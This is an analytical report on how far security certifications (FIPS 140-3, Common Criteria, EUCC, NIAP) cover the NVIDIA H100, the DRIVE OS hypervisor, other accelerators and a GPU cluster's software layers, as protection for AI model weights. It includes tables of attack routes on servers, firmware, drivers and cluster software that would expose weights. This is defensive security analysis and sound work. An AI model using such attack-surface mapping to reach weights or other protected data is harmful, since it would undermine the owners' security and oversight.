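The H100's certificate is a validation under the FIPS 140-3 programme, which tests only cryptography. According to NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026), the US and Canadian authorities validate laboratories' test results for modules that protect "Sensitive Information", a US term that excludes classified data. So even the programme's highest level was not meant for the classified data that Type 1 equipment protects.

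The maker first defines the module's boundary, which encloses the hardware, firmware and software that perform the cryptography and hold the keys. The boundary can contain a whole appliance or a small part of one chip. Modules in the government's queue in July 2026 ranged from network switches and encrypted drives to a single random-number generator, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). A well-known product name on a certificate is therefore little guide to how much of the product the laboratory tested.

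The laboratory runs the module's algorithms on inputs with known answers and reviews the design documents and source code. It also confirms that the module tests itself at start-up and can erase its keys. The laboratory checks the module against a fixed list of requirements and, unlike Common Criteria evaluators, does not have to search for unknown flaws.

The four levels differ mainly in physical protection and in how the module identifies its operators. The examples below come from Corsec, a consultancy that worked on the H100; Thales TCT (2026), which makes key-storage devices; and atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, which also lists certificates under the standard's predecessor, FIPS 140-2.

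| Level | Main additions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly; no special physical protection | Security processor in AMD's "Turin" server chips |
| 2 | Visible signs of tampering; operators log in to a role, such as administrator | NVIDIA H100 |
| 3 | The module reacts to tampering by erasing its keys; operators log in as individuals | Thales Luna T-Series |
| 4 | Protection on every side, and against abnormal voltage and temperature | IBM 4770 security module |

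A module receives separate grades in several areas, and its overall level is the lowest of these grades. For example, atsec lists some Apple modules at Level 2 overall with Level 3 physical security.

At Level 2, someone who opens the module leaves a mark but may still get the keys. The mark is useful if an inspector looks for it and the owner can replace the keys before a thief uses them. It is much less useful for protecting weights, because the owner cannot recall a copied model. Regularly inspecting the thousands of GPUs inside an AI cluster's closed servers would also be a large job. Level 2 is also lower than the Level 3 that the draft SL5 standard specifies for encryptors between sites.

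### From launch to certificate 5446

Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced the Level 2 validation and gave the certificate's number, 5446, but not its date. If NIST issues numbers in order, the certificate dates from 28 or 29 July 2026. Number 5445 dates from 28 July, according to atsec. Thales announced its module's validation on 29 July, and ExecutiveBiz reports that the module's certificate is number 5450.

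Public lists show most of the earlier steps. A module appears on the first list once its maker has a contract with an accredited laboratory and the laboratory has the module and its documents (NIST, 2026). The module moves to a second list, the government's queue, when the laboratory submits its test report.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2022 | NVIDIA issues the first product brief for the H100's plug-in card |
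| 22 February 2024 | Earliest date on the laboratory list |
| 25 August 2025 | New date on the laboratory list |
| 14 October 2025 | Still on the laboratory list |
| 24 July 2026 | In the government queue, under review |
| About 28 July 2026 | Certificate 5446 |

An August 2025 copy of sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* gives February 2024 as the date on the laboratory list, but the October copy, *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), gives a date 18 months later. The change is odd. NVIDIA may have submitted a changed module, or the laboratory may have renewed an old entry.

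Counting from the earlier date, the H100 spent almost 20 months at the laboratory stage and no more than nine and a half months in the government queue. It may have spent some of the laboratory stage waiting, because a module can join the list before testing begins. NIST says it has no detailed information about modules on this list and does not know when their reports will arrive.

The certificate came three years and ten months after the product brief from NVIDIA (2022). NVIDIA took almost 17 months of that time to get the H100 onto the laboratory list. Most of the delay came before the government had anything to review, so a faster queue at NIST could not have removed it. By July 2026 NVIDIA was already selling newer GPUs, so frontier model developers had been buying and using H100s without a validation for most of the chips' useful life.

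### What the H100 certificate covers

Every validated module has a public security policy that states its boundary, approved functions, and hardware and firmware versions. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), for example, is 73 pages long and begins with the module's security levels and specification. Corsec's announcement omits the H100's boundary and firmware versions and refers readers to the policy on NIST's website. A buyer should compare that policy with the cards in the cluster, because NVIDIA sells the H100 in more than one form and a card with different firmware would not be the validated module.

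The functions most likely to be inside the boundary are those that support confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the host's processor. In this mode the GPU can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the firmware and configuration it is running. Encryption and attestation both depend on keys and standard algorithms, which FIPS laboratories test.

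Wherever NVIDIA set the module's boundary, the tests do not cover other functions. Corsec's announcement mentions Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that divides one GPU among several users, and says it helps the H100 to "securely accelerate workloads". FIPS 140-3 has no test for the separation of those users, because it depends on memory controls rather than on cryptography, but a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that the validation covers it.

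Four possible attacks on a server with H100s show how much the certificate could contribute.

| Attack | Would the validation help? |
|---|---|
| Recording traffic between the host and the GPU | Yes, if link encryption is inside the boundary and switched on |
| Opening a card to read its keys | A little: the attack should leave visible signs |
| Using a firmware flaw to read another user's memory | No: the tests do not examine memory separation |
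| Taking over the driver on the host | No: the driver is ordinary host software, not part of the GPU |

Even a correct attestation report has limited value against the last two attacks. Validated cryptography gives reason to believe that the report came from a real H100 and that nobody altered it in transit. But if the firmware named in the report has a serious flaw, the GPU is still vulnerable even though the report is accurate.

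The validation is still useful because someone outside NVIDIA has now checked some part of the H100 for errors in random-number generation and key handling.

### How long the government queue takes

The public record of the H100's time in the queue is incomplete, but sec-certs has tracked other modules day by day. Three are for similar equipment: a security engine on Amazon's Nitro cards, which handle networking and storage for its cloud servers; the control section of an Intel network card; and the security controller of Vera, NVIDIA's new server processor. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* gives the figures for Vera, and sec-certs has similar entries for the other two.

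| Module | Joined the queue | Days before review began | Days of review and corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro security engine | 24 May 2025 | 329 | 48 | 377 |
| Intel network card | 7 June 2025 | 250 | 91 | 341 |
| NVIDIA Vera security controller | 21 August 2026 | 26 | 51 so far | 77 by 6 November 2026 |

The Amazon module spent about seven-eighths of its year in the process waiting for a reviewer. The review took 25 days, and the laboratory and the government then took another 23 days to settle comments. For modules like this, adding reviewers would shorten the process far more than easing the requirements would.

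Vera's module waited less than a month for review, which suggests that the backlog has shrunk, though one module is weak evidence. By early November, the review had not finished and had already lasted longer than Amazon's entire review and corrections. Still, NVIDIA submitted this module to the government much earlier in the product's life than it did with the H100. If the review ends soon, operators could have a validated security controller while Vera is still current.

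These totals exclude the laboratory stage. A company that planned for a year in the queue could easily need two or three years from its first contract with a laboratory, as NVIDIA did with the H100.

### The DRIVE OS hypervisor

The Dutch certificate of 19 February 2026 concerns DRIVE OS, which runs on NVIDIA's computers for cars and does more than encrypt. Its hypervisor lets several virtual machines share one chip. A car maker might run driver assistance in one and the dashboard display in another, so that a fault or an intruder in the display cannot reach the brakes. AI data centres need the same kind of separation between customers or between a model and the tools that manage the server.

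The evaluated product consists of four binary files, whose roles NVIDIA (2025) describes in the security target.

| File | Role |
|---|---|
| kernel.bin | The hypervisor's core, which keeps the memory of the virtual machines apart and shares out the hardware |
| sidekick | A helper for each virtual machine, which takes some work away from the core |
| sysmgr | Manager that controls changes of state, for the virtual machines and the whole system |
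| pct.bin | Table of configuration data for the platform |

All four are at version 6.0.9.3.1, and Brown states that the results apply only to that version. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* lists the certificate as valid until February 2031 and records no maintenance updates.

The hypervisor relies on the Orin chip it runs on, the firmware that starts the chip, and the software in the processor's secure world, but the laboratory did not evaluate any of these as part of the product. The boot firmware has to ensure that the hypervisor's configuration data is correct and authentic. If an attacker could replace that firmware, the hypervisor would start with whatever settings the attacker chose, and every statement in the certificate would still be true. This is a serious omission for protecting model weights, because firmware of this kind is among the parts that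 most need assurance.

NVIDIA also limits its claims about the hypervisor. In the security target, it claims that virtual machines cannot read each other's memory without permission, but states that the product "does not fully guarantee temporal isolation". One virtual machine may therefore affect the timing of another, which is how programs could signal to each other in INTEGRITY-178B. NVIDIA also does not guarantee that the hypervisor will stay available. Supporting all of these guarantees would have taken a lot of work, but a data-centre operator would want at least an analysis of how fast a key could leak through timing.

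The evaluators spent all three weeks of their penetration testing on logical attacks, which go through software rather than the chip itself. They ran at least some of their own tests on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. An emulator makes the hypervisor's behavior easier to observe but may not reproduce faults in the Orin chip. The EAL4 test covers attacks only up to the Enhanced-Basic level, so an attacker with one expert and several months would exceed it.

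All three site-audit reports date from 17 February 2026, two days before the certificate. NVIDIA last revised the security target on 1 December, so the audits may have delayed the certificate after the work on the software was largely complete.

### How old the hypervisor was when it passed

The documents indicate roughly when version 6.0.9.3.1 was released, though neither Brown nor NVIDIA gives a date. The security target's history also shows how the evaluation proceeded.

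| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | First draft of the security target |
| 4 October 2024 | NVIDIA revises the scope of the product |
| 14 February to 23 March 2025 | Dates on the developer guide, installation guide and a further manual for version 6.0.9.3.1 |
| 21 May 2025 | NVIDIA updates the security target after a code review and a change of product version |
| August to November 2025 | NVIDIA answers three rounds of comments |
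| 1 December 2025 | Final security target |
| 19 February 2026 | Certificate |

If customers received the software when NVIDIA finished the manuals, it was about 11 months old when it passed. If the version change in May 2025 marks the release, it was nine months old. The project took a little over 18 months from the first draft, within Young's old estimate of one to two years for EAL4.

The change in May shows that a developer can move to a newer version during an evaluation. This makes the certificate less out of date, but the evaluators need enough time with the new version, so the developer eventually has to stop switching. NVIDIA stopped at least nine months before the evaluation ended. That delay is tolerable for a car, because its maker expects to use the same software for years.

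A data-centre operator cannot use this certificate, because the hypervisor is automotive software for a different chip. Its configuration is set at startup and cannot be changed afterwards, which suits a car with a fixed set of functions. A cloud provider creates and removes virtual machines all day, and the code for this would add work to the evaluation.

To reach EAL4, NVIDIA had to give a commercial laboratory access to its sites and the hypervisor's source code. Secrecy alone therefore does not rule out evaluating NVIDIA's data-centre firmware, although the company may guard that code more closely than its car software.

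### Firmware written in SPARK

NVIDIA has stronger evidence for some code that has no certificate. Since about 2018, its engineers have written some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada with tools for proving properties of code. AdaCore, which develops the tools, has published an account of the project. It describes components including the code that authenticates GPU firmware, start-up code, and parts of a separation kernel, which divides a small processor inside the GPU among several firmware tasks.

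Start-up code of this kind is part of the chip's root of trust, the code and keys that everything else on the chip relies on. It runs first and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before that firmware can run. An attacker who defeats this check can load altered firmware, which can then report a false identity.

SPARK can prove two different things about such code. The first is the absence of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of a buffer. For example, a loader might read a firmware file's length from the file's first few bytes, then copy that many bytes into memory. In C, the language of most firmware, a programmer can forget to check that the length fits, and an attacker can then use a false length to overwrite the loader itself. The SPARK tools complete their proof only if the code rules this out for every possible file.

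A loader with no run-time errors could still accept a file with a forged signature, because doing so wouldn't cause one. To rule this out, an engineer has to write a specification, for example that the loader returns "accept" only when the signature matches NVIDIA's key. The tools can then prove that the code meets it. Writing specifications takes skill and time, so companies usually do it only for a few crucial functions. NVIDIA seems to have generally aimed for code without run-time errors, and to have proved specific security properties for selected components such as the separation kernel.

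Even the weaker proof is valuable because it rules out memory errors in all the code it covers. These errors are among the most common ways to break into firmware written in C, and three weeks of penetration testing can find only some of them. The evidence that memory errors are absent is therefore stronger for NVIDIA's proved firmware than for the certified DRIVE OS hypervisor, whose list of requirements on sec-certs includes no formal model or proof.

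But a proof by the vendor is not certification. NVIDIA chose the components and wrote the specifications, and it does not appear to have published either the code or the proofs. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the specifications are correct, whether the firmware in a particular GPU was built from the proved source code, or what assumptions about the processor the proofs depend on. Anyone can download seL4's code and rerun its proof, but NVIDIA's customers have to rely on statements from NVIDIA and from AdaCore, which has a product to sell.

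An evaluator could settle many of these doubts. The start-up code and the separation kernel are small and single-purpose, and they already have some formal specifications, so they are much better candidates for EAL6 than the rest of the GPU's software. NVIDIA would still have to produce a formal security model and the other evidence EAL6 requires, and there is no public sign that it has applied.

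### Accelerators from other makers

AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also make AI accelerators. The public lists contain certificates or applications for some of these companies' security products but do not name the accelerators.

| Company | AI accelerator | Closest products on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Instinct | Security processors in its "Genoa" and "Turin" server chips, validated at FIPS Level 1 in 2025 |
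| Google | TPU | Encryption engines and a random-number generator, in testing or review |
| Amazon | Trainium | Security engine on Nitro cards, at the final stage of validation in June 2026 |
| Huawei | Ascend | iTrustee 5.0, a secure operating system with a Dutch Common Criteria certificate that ended in December 2024 |

AMD also had Versal, a family of configurable chips, at a laboratory in November 2026. Some Versal chips can run AI programs, but AMD sells other products for training large models. Several of Google's modules have the same names as Intel's, which suggests that both companies are validating parts of the same design. sec-certs classifies Huawei's iTrustee as an operating system, and its certificate did not cover Huawei's Ascend chips.

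Another accelerator could have a certificate that these lists don't show. atsec's list covers only certificates that atsec worked on, and a maker can keep a module's name off the government's lists. Few makers seem to do so while a module is at a laboratory. On 28 November 2026, NIST's list of modules at that stage withheld one name out of 226. The same list had no entry for NVIDIA, so no successor to the H100 was openly at a laboratory, though one could have been at a later stage.

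Makers certify server processors, network cards and storage because cloud companies sell to government agencies that must buy validated cryptography, and most of that cryptography runs in those parts. An accelerator needs validation only when it encrypts something itself, as the H100 does in confidential computing. No comparable purchasing rule makes agencies ask for evidence that an accelerator keeps different users' data separate, so its maker has little commercial reason to pay for an evaluation of that.

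## What a product change does to a certificate

Under every regime, a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. An accelerator maker that obtained a certificate would therefore soon have to decide what to do about its next firmware release. If that release fixed a security flaw, customers would have to either install uncertified firmware or keep a flaw that attackers may know about.

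Suppose the Model 200, the imaginary network encryptor with firmware 4.2, holds a certificate under every regime that covers encryptors. Its firmware fails to check the length of one type of incoming packet, so an attacker on the outer network can send an overlong packet, overwrite part of the memory and read the encryption keys. The maker writes firmware 4.3, which adds a three-line length check and changes nothing else.

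### Minor and major changes under Common Criteria

*Assurance Continuity* (2021), published by CCDB, the board that maintains Common Criteria, sets out the international rules. The product's maker writes an impact analysis report that describes the change and identifies which parts of the original evidence are affected. The maker sends the report to the authority that issued the certificate, which decides whether the change is minor or major.

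After a minor change, the authority adds firmware 4.3 to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short maintenance report. The maker must have tested the new version, but a laboratory usually doesn't repeat any work. A major change requires a re-evaluation, in which a laboratory reuses the earlier results that still apply. The product then gets a new certificate.

Which of these the three-line fix would be is hard to predict. CCDB offers examples but no fixed method, and warns that a bug fix could be either, because changing a tiny part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance. One of its examples suggests that the answer depends on the level, and that a more thorough original evaluation makes the certificate harder to carry over to a new version. At EAL1 a source code change is typically minor, since the code was never part of the evidence. At EAL6 the maker has matched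 all the security code to the design, so the same three lines affect the code, the tests and probably the vulnerability analysis.

Frequent releases make this worse because several minor changes can together count as a major one. Maintenance also generally stops two years after certification, although many certificates last five years.

Maintenance also does not account for new methods of attack. A product could receive ten approved patches without anyone testing it against techniques discovered since the original evaluation. To get that testing, the sponsor has to request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis of the unchanged product. Under the international rules, a product that fails the re-assessment can keep its certificate if the sponsor lets the authority publish the lower resistance it achieved.

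NIAP follows the same approach in the United States. In 2025 its evaluation scheme, CCEVS, extended a certificate for CertAgent, software that issues digital certificates, from patch level 0.3 to 0.4 based on the maker's impact analysis. It applied guidance from 2008. European smartcard makers have more help predicting the outcome, because the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) gives examples of minor and major changes to their products. There appears to be no equivalent for GPU firmware.

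### Installing the fix first under the EU scheme

The EU has its own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, with stricter definitions and a faster route for urgent fixes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. Firmware 4.3 would therefore need a re-evaluation, however small the change is. Without the faster route, this rule would be perverse, because the changes customers need soonest would take the longest to certify.

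The faster route is in the scheme's original regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal. A maker can have its patching process certified along with the product. The laboratory checks that the maker built the update mechanism as described, that the mechanism works, and that changes to the separated parts cannot affect the security of the rest. After certification, the maker can release three kinds of patch at once, as long as it takes the next step within five working days:

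- If the patch affects only code outside the evaluated part, the maker reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
- If the patch is a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the maker sends it to the laboratory for review.
- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the maker sends it for re-evaluation, and customers can use it in the meantime.

A flaw that exposes encryption keys is surely critical, so the Model 200's customers could install firmware 4.3 on the day of its release. An operator could therefore meet the SL5 benchmark's seven-day deadline for critical updates while following the scheme's rules. A major change that fixes a less serious flaw has to go through the ordinary review first.

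These rules give makers a reason to define the evaluated part narrowly, so that more of their patches fall outside it. This makes updates cheaper, but the certificate then covers less of what the buyer relies on.

ISO (2023) has published a similar extension for Common Criteria in general. Evaluators assess the initial product and the maker's process for handling patches, but not the patched product. This gives a buyer grounds to trust the maker's process, but no direct evidence about firmware 4.3. That may be enough against criminals, but an SL5 attacker might have an agent inside the maker, who could use the approved patching process to get into every customer's equipment.

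### FIPS 140-3 revalidation

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) divides submissions into twelve categories. One is for new modules, and most of the rest are for changes to validated ones. Even for a change unrelated to security, an accredited laboratory must confirm that the change is harmless, test the new version and send the result to the government. A change that fits none of the change categories makes the product a new module, which needs full validation.

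If the code that reads packets is outside the module's boundary, the validated part hasn't changed and firmware 4.3 might need no FIPS work. If it is inside, the maker could use the category for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs). Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) describes how makers, laboratories and NIST together worked out a quick route for such fixes. Under the previous version of the standard, NIST waived its fee for them and handled them as fast as the simplest changes, according to atsec's *Zen or the art of FIPS certificate maintenance*. If more than 30% of the security-relevant part had changed, however, the maker needed a new validation.

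US agencies face an extreme form of this dilemma. Under the manual's rule, data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as unprotected plaintext. An agency that installs firmware 4.3 before it is revalidated therefore counts as sending its data unencrypted, while an agency that keeps the exploitable version remains compliant. Patching first makes the network safer, but the agency then has to explain the lapse in validation to its auditors.

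### NSA-approved and cross-domain products

A product on the NSA's list for CSfC depends on two other certificates, one from NIAP and one under FIPS, so a single fix can start a procedure for each. The maker has also promised the NSA to fix vulnerabilities promptly, and can hardly keep that promise if it waits for both procedures to finish. In the meantime, the authorizing official at the agency using the product has to judge whether the fixed version is safe to run, and the NSA can check the installation when its registration comes up for annual renewal. The rules on changes to Type 1 equipment are presumably classified.

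Suppose the encryptor's maker used the same faulty code in a cross-domain solution, a device that moves files between networks. Owners have to keep such devices patched, but the criteria for when a patch must go back to the laboratory are probably in the restricted part of Raise the Bar. The Pentagon has the power to disconnect a dangerous device, so officials can avoid the dilemma by switching the device off until the fix is ready. An AI company could do this with a gateway, but doing it with a training cluster would be very costly.

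| Regime | Trigger | Work required | Typical time | Can customers install the fix first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, minor change | Little or no effect on the evidence | Maker's impact analysis and tests; authority's review | No published figure | Yes, but without a valid certificate until the authority accepts it |
| Common Criteria, major change | Substantial effect on the evidence, or new security claims | Re-evaluation by a laboratory | More than eight months for the nearly unchanged Fox diode | Yes, but without a valid certificate until re-evaluation ends |
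| EUCC patch management | Critical vulnerability in a product whose patching process is certified | Re-evaluation by a laboratory | Five working days to submit; no figure for the rest | Yes, with the scheme's permission |
| FIPS 140-3 | Any change to the module | Laboratory's checks and tests, then government review | About a year in the queue for two recent new modules; no figure for urgent fixes | Yes, but the module counts as unvalidated until the government accepts it |
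| NIAP | Any change to the certified product | Impact analysis, or a new evaluation | Up to 180 days for a new evaluation; no figure for maintenance | Yes, but without a valid certificate until NIAP accepts it |
| CSfC | Change to a listed component or to the NSA's design | Component's NIAP and FIPS procedures; agency's own tests | Registration renewed yearly | The agency's official decides |
| Type 1 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
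| Cross-domain | Patch, serious finding or yearly review | Threshold for a new laboratory test not public | Six to nine months for a full laboratory test; one to two days for an urgent approval | The site's official and the Pentagon's board decide |

### For and against tying a certificate to one version

The best-known example used to argue for strict rules comes from Debian, a popular version of Linux. In 2006 a developer removed two lines from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, because a testing tool had complained about them. The lines fed randomness into the generator used to make keys. For almost two years afterward, Debian machines picked each key of a given type and size from fewer than 33,000 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The developer thought the change was harmless and would probably have said so in an impact analysis.

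Updates can also be malicious. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in routine updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Customers who had stayed on an older, examined version would have avoided the backdoor. This kind of attack matters more for SL5 than the Debian accident, because a state that wants a model's weights has a strong reason to attack the update process.

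The case against strict rules is that certified versions have serious flaws too. In 2017 researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, showed that a library on certified Infineon chips generated RSA keys that an attacker could break. About 760,000 Estonian identity cards used the chips. Estonia suspended the cards' digital certificates and let people update the cards remotely to a different algorithm that the chips already supported. If the authorities had insisted on the previous configuration, the cards would have kept using weak keys.

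Certification can also take so long that a newer version replaces the product before the certificate is issued. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 of the Go programming language's cryptographic module had been in government review since early December 2025, and the reviewers had not yet sent any comments. The developers were already preparing version 1.26.0 for its own validation.

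The accident and the attack are good reasons for someone outside the maker to examine each change, but weaker reasons to make customers wait months for the result. An expert with access to the code could read firmware 4.3's three changed lines in minutes and check their effects in a few days. Most of the delay comes from paperwork and queues. When a flaw has been published, waiting is usually riskier than installing an unreviewed fix, because any competent attacker can exploit the flaw at once, while few could corrupt the fix. An SL5 operator has to worry about both kinds of attacker, so it would want a quick outside review before installing anything.

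### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A new test of these rules began on 2 December 2026, when the NSA urged everyone who runs or supplies US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that new equipment for those systems must use such algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal government's deadline for the whole switch from 2035 to 2030. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call the same day in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026).

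Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed part of the reason in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

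The work this would require depends on what the certified module already contains. If a laboratory has tested the new algorithms in it, an administrator may only have to change some settings that the certificate allows. If the maker has to write new code, the work is much greater. FIPS 140-3 has a category for algorithms that gain an official test after validation, but it permits no changes to code or configuration, so it helps only modules that already run the algorithm in their approved mode. Another category covers algorithm transitions and may shorten the work for some products, but many others would need a substantial update or a full validation. Under Common Criteria, the security target usually names the algorithms in its functional requirements, and changing those requirements counts as a major change.

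Some equipment cannot switch algorithms. A chip's start-up code may be in permanent memory, with a fixed algorithm for checking the firmware's signature. If that algorithm becomes unsafe, no update can replace it. The NSA told organisations to identify equipment they cannot patch. It also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Before buying accelerators, an AI developer should ask whether the signature-checking algorithm can be replaced, because the start-up code protects all the firmware that handles the weights.

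The queue for FIPS validation looks too slow for the companies' timetable. There are 207 days between the joint statement and the end of June 2027. The Intel network card spent 341 days in the government queue, so a module that joined on the day of the statement and moved at the same speed would finish in November 2027. The more recent Vera module waited only 26 days for its review to begin. If a new module waited that long and its review took 91 days, as Intel's did, the total would be 117 days. That would leave about three months for the maker to write the code and the laboratory to test it. A module already at a laboratory with the new algorithms might manage that, but one whose maker started in December almost certainly would not, given that the H100 spent almost 20 months at the laboratory stage.

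A rush of submissions would lengthen the wait. NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that reports go to reviewers as resources become available. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* says post-quantum modules share the queue with ordinary ones, though Keyfactor sells software for managing the switch to post-quantum cryptography and so has an interest in making the problem look urgent. The load was already growing because makers of modules validated to the older FIPS 140-2 also need new certificates. Under a schedule published by CMVP, the office that runs the validations, those modules have not been acceptable for new systems since 21 September 2026.

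More reviewers would help with only part of the process. In the 91 days after the Intel module's review began, the laboratory spent 40 days dealing with comments and the government spent one, according to sec-certs.

The authorities have shortened the queue before by checking less. They relied more on the laboratory's report and issued interim validations, which last two years instead of five. NIST calls this a temporary measure. Repeating it for post-quantum updates would be reasonable, since a correct implementation of a sound algorithm is probably safer than a fully reviewed implementation of a weak one. But mistakes like Debian's are likely in new cryptographic code, and less checking would make them easier to miss.

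Private companies don't have to wait for validation, because the FIPS rules bind only federal agencies and those who sell to them. Anthropic and OpenAI can switch their internal systems as soon as working software exists, which is the main reason their date is realistic. If an agency did the same with an unvalidated module, its traffic would again officially count as plaintext. But adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic, as DiMolfetta reported, and a later switch can't protect what they have recorded. If they record model weights being sent between two sites and later break the encryption, they have the model.

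There may be more such switches. In separate papers that week, Anthropic described a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards. The method is not a practical attack, and Anthropic says it is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. Still, Otto quotes the company as being "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. In its advisory, the NSA put as much weight on being able to replace an algorithm as on the strength of any one of them. General Dynamics designed for such replacements more than 15 years ago by giving the KG-530 a configurable chip.

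## A GPU cluster measured against the regimes

Every layer of an AI cluster has its own maker and release schedule, so an operator would have to apply the rules on product changes to many products at once. One example is a cluster of HGX B200 servers, each with eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. The servers run Linux and R580, a driver branch that NVIDIA supports for several years. The table lists the cluster's layers from the bottom up.

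| Layer | Source code | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and root of trust | Closed | Load altered GPU firmware that appears genuine |
| GPU firmware | Closed | Read the weights in GPU memory |
| Kernel driver | Kernel module open, the rest closed | Read the weights on their way to the GPU |
| CUDA libraries, which pass a program's calculations to the GPU | Mostly closed | Read the weights from inside the program that uses them |
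| Host firmware and management controller | Mostly closed | Take over the server before its operating system starts |
| Hypervisor and operating system | Open, if both are part of Linux | Read the memory of every program |
| Network cards and switches | Closed firmware | Copy any weights that cross the network unencrypted |
| Scheduler | Open for Slurm and Kubernetes, two common choices | Start a job that has permission to read the weights |
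| Machine-learning framework | Open for PyTorch | Read the weights directly |

In an ordinary configuration, an attacker who controls any one layer has a route to at least part of the weights. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the weights to stay secret, therefore includes almost the whole machine.

Few makers publish the size of their code. Linux has about 40 million lines, though most are drivers that a given server never loads. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is tens of megabytes when compiled. By comparison, the formally verified seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C.

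### From the boot ROM to the CUDA libraries

According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, a small processor on the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor, starts from permanent memory as soon as the GPU has power. The host's driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which checks and starts the resource manager, the large program that runs the GPU from then on.

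Older Ampere GPUs needed more stages and relied more on the driver. The newer sequence should be easier to evaluate. Hopper GPUs (such as the H100) and Blackwell GPUs share it, so a laboratory could probably reuse much of its work from one generation to the next. However, the signature uses 3,072-bit RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. It is unclear whether NVIDIA can change the algorithm in GPUs it has already sold.

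An evaluator also needs a specification to compare the firmware with, and NVIDIA has published little. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, studied the H100's protected mode by modifying the kernel module, its only open-source component. They pieced together the rest from patents and presentations, which are inconsistent about which GPU processor produces the attestation report. NVIDIA presumably has better internal documents and could show them to a laboratory, as it must have done for its DRIVE OS hypervisor.

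Of the layers, the driver and the resource manager have the worst public record. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU driver, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. The flaws affected kernel-level code and firmware, among other parts, on Windows and Linux. NVIDIA rated 63 high in severity and 35 medium. The SPARK tools rule out several of the listed types, such as reading and writing outside the permitted memory, in the firmware NVIDIA has proved.

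The CUDA libraries depend closely on the driver. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes for the GPU's protected mode that the mode does not yet support the compatibility features that normally let customers combine different CUDA and driver versions. An operator who uses the mode therefore has to change the libraries and driver together, and an evaluator would have to treat them as a pair.

### Host, network and cluster software

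The server's baseboard management controller has also needed security updates. In September 2025, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced fixes for the controllers in its DGX and HGX systems. Eleven months later, *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do, 2026) reported flaws in the software that manages NVIDIA's cluster networks. *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) listed the advisory on those flaws among several that NVIDIA published together.

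The most serious flaw was in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, which automates the setup and management of physical servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reported 14 flaws, including a login credential written into the code, which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Another important function could be used without logging in. Every version before 2.0 was affected. An attacker who took over this software could probably reinstall servers across the cluster.

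Finding these two mistakes does not take a state's resources. A competent laboratory working at EAL4, or even lower, would have a good chance of noticing a built-in credential. Modest evaluation could therefore improve cluster software considerably, though it would give little assurance against an SL5 attacker.

Software that serves models to users also needs regular fixes. In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned of flaws in Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's program for serving models. In May, OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, had told its sites about flaws in Triton, another NVIDIA serving library and the GPU driver. It considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its members.

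PyTorch and the developer's own training code are at the top of the stack. Researchers may change the training code several times a day, so there is no stable version to send to a laboratory. The scheduler changes less often, but it is difficult to evaluate because it is designed to start any program an authorised person requests, and a thief using a researcher's stolen account looks like an authorised person.

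### What confidential computing removes

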